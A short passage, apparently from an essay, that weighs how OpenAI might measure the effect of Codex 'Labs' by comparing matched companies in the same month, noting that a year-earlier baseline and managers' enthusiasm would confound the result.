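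Where random assignment is impractical, OpenAI could compare companies that had Labs with companies that didn't, using data from the same month and matching them on number of developers and Codex use. A comparison with the year before, as in the GitHub study, would be a poor choice because the models were much weaker then. OpenAI couldn't easily match companies on how much their managers wanted Codex to succeed, which may be one of the main reasons they asked for a Lab.
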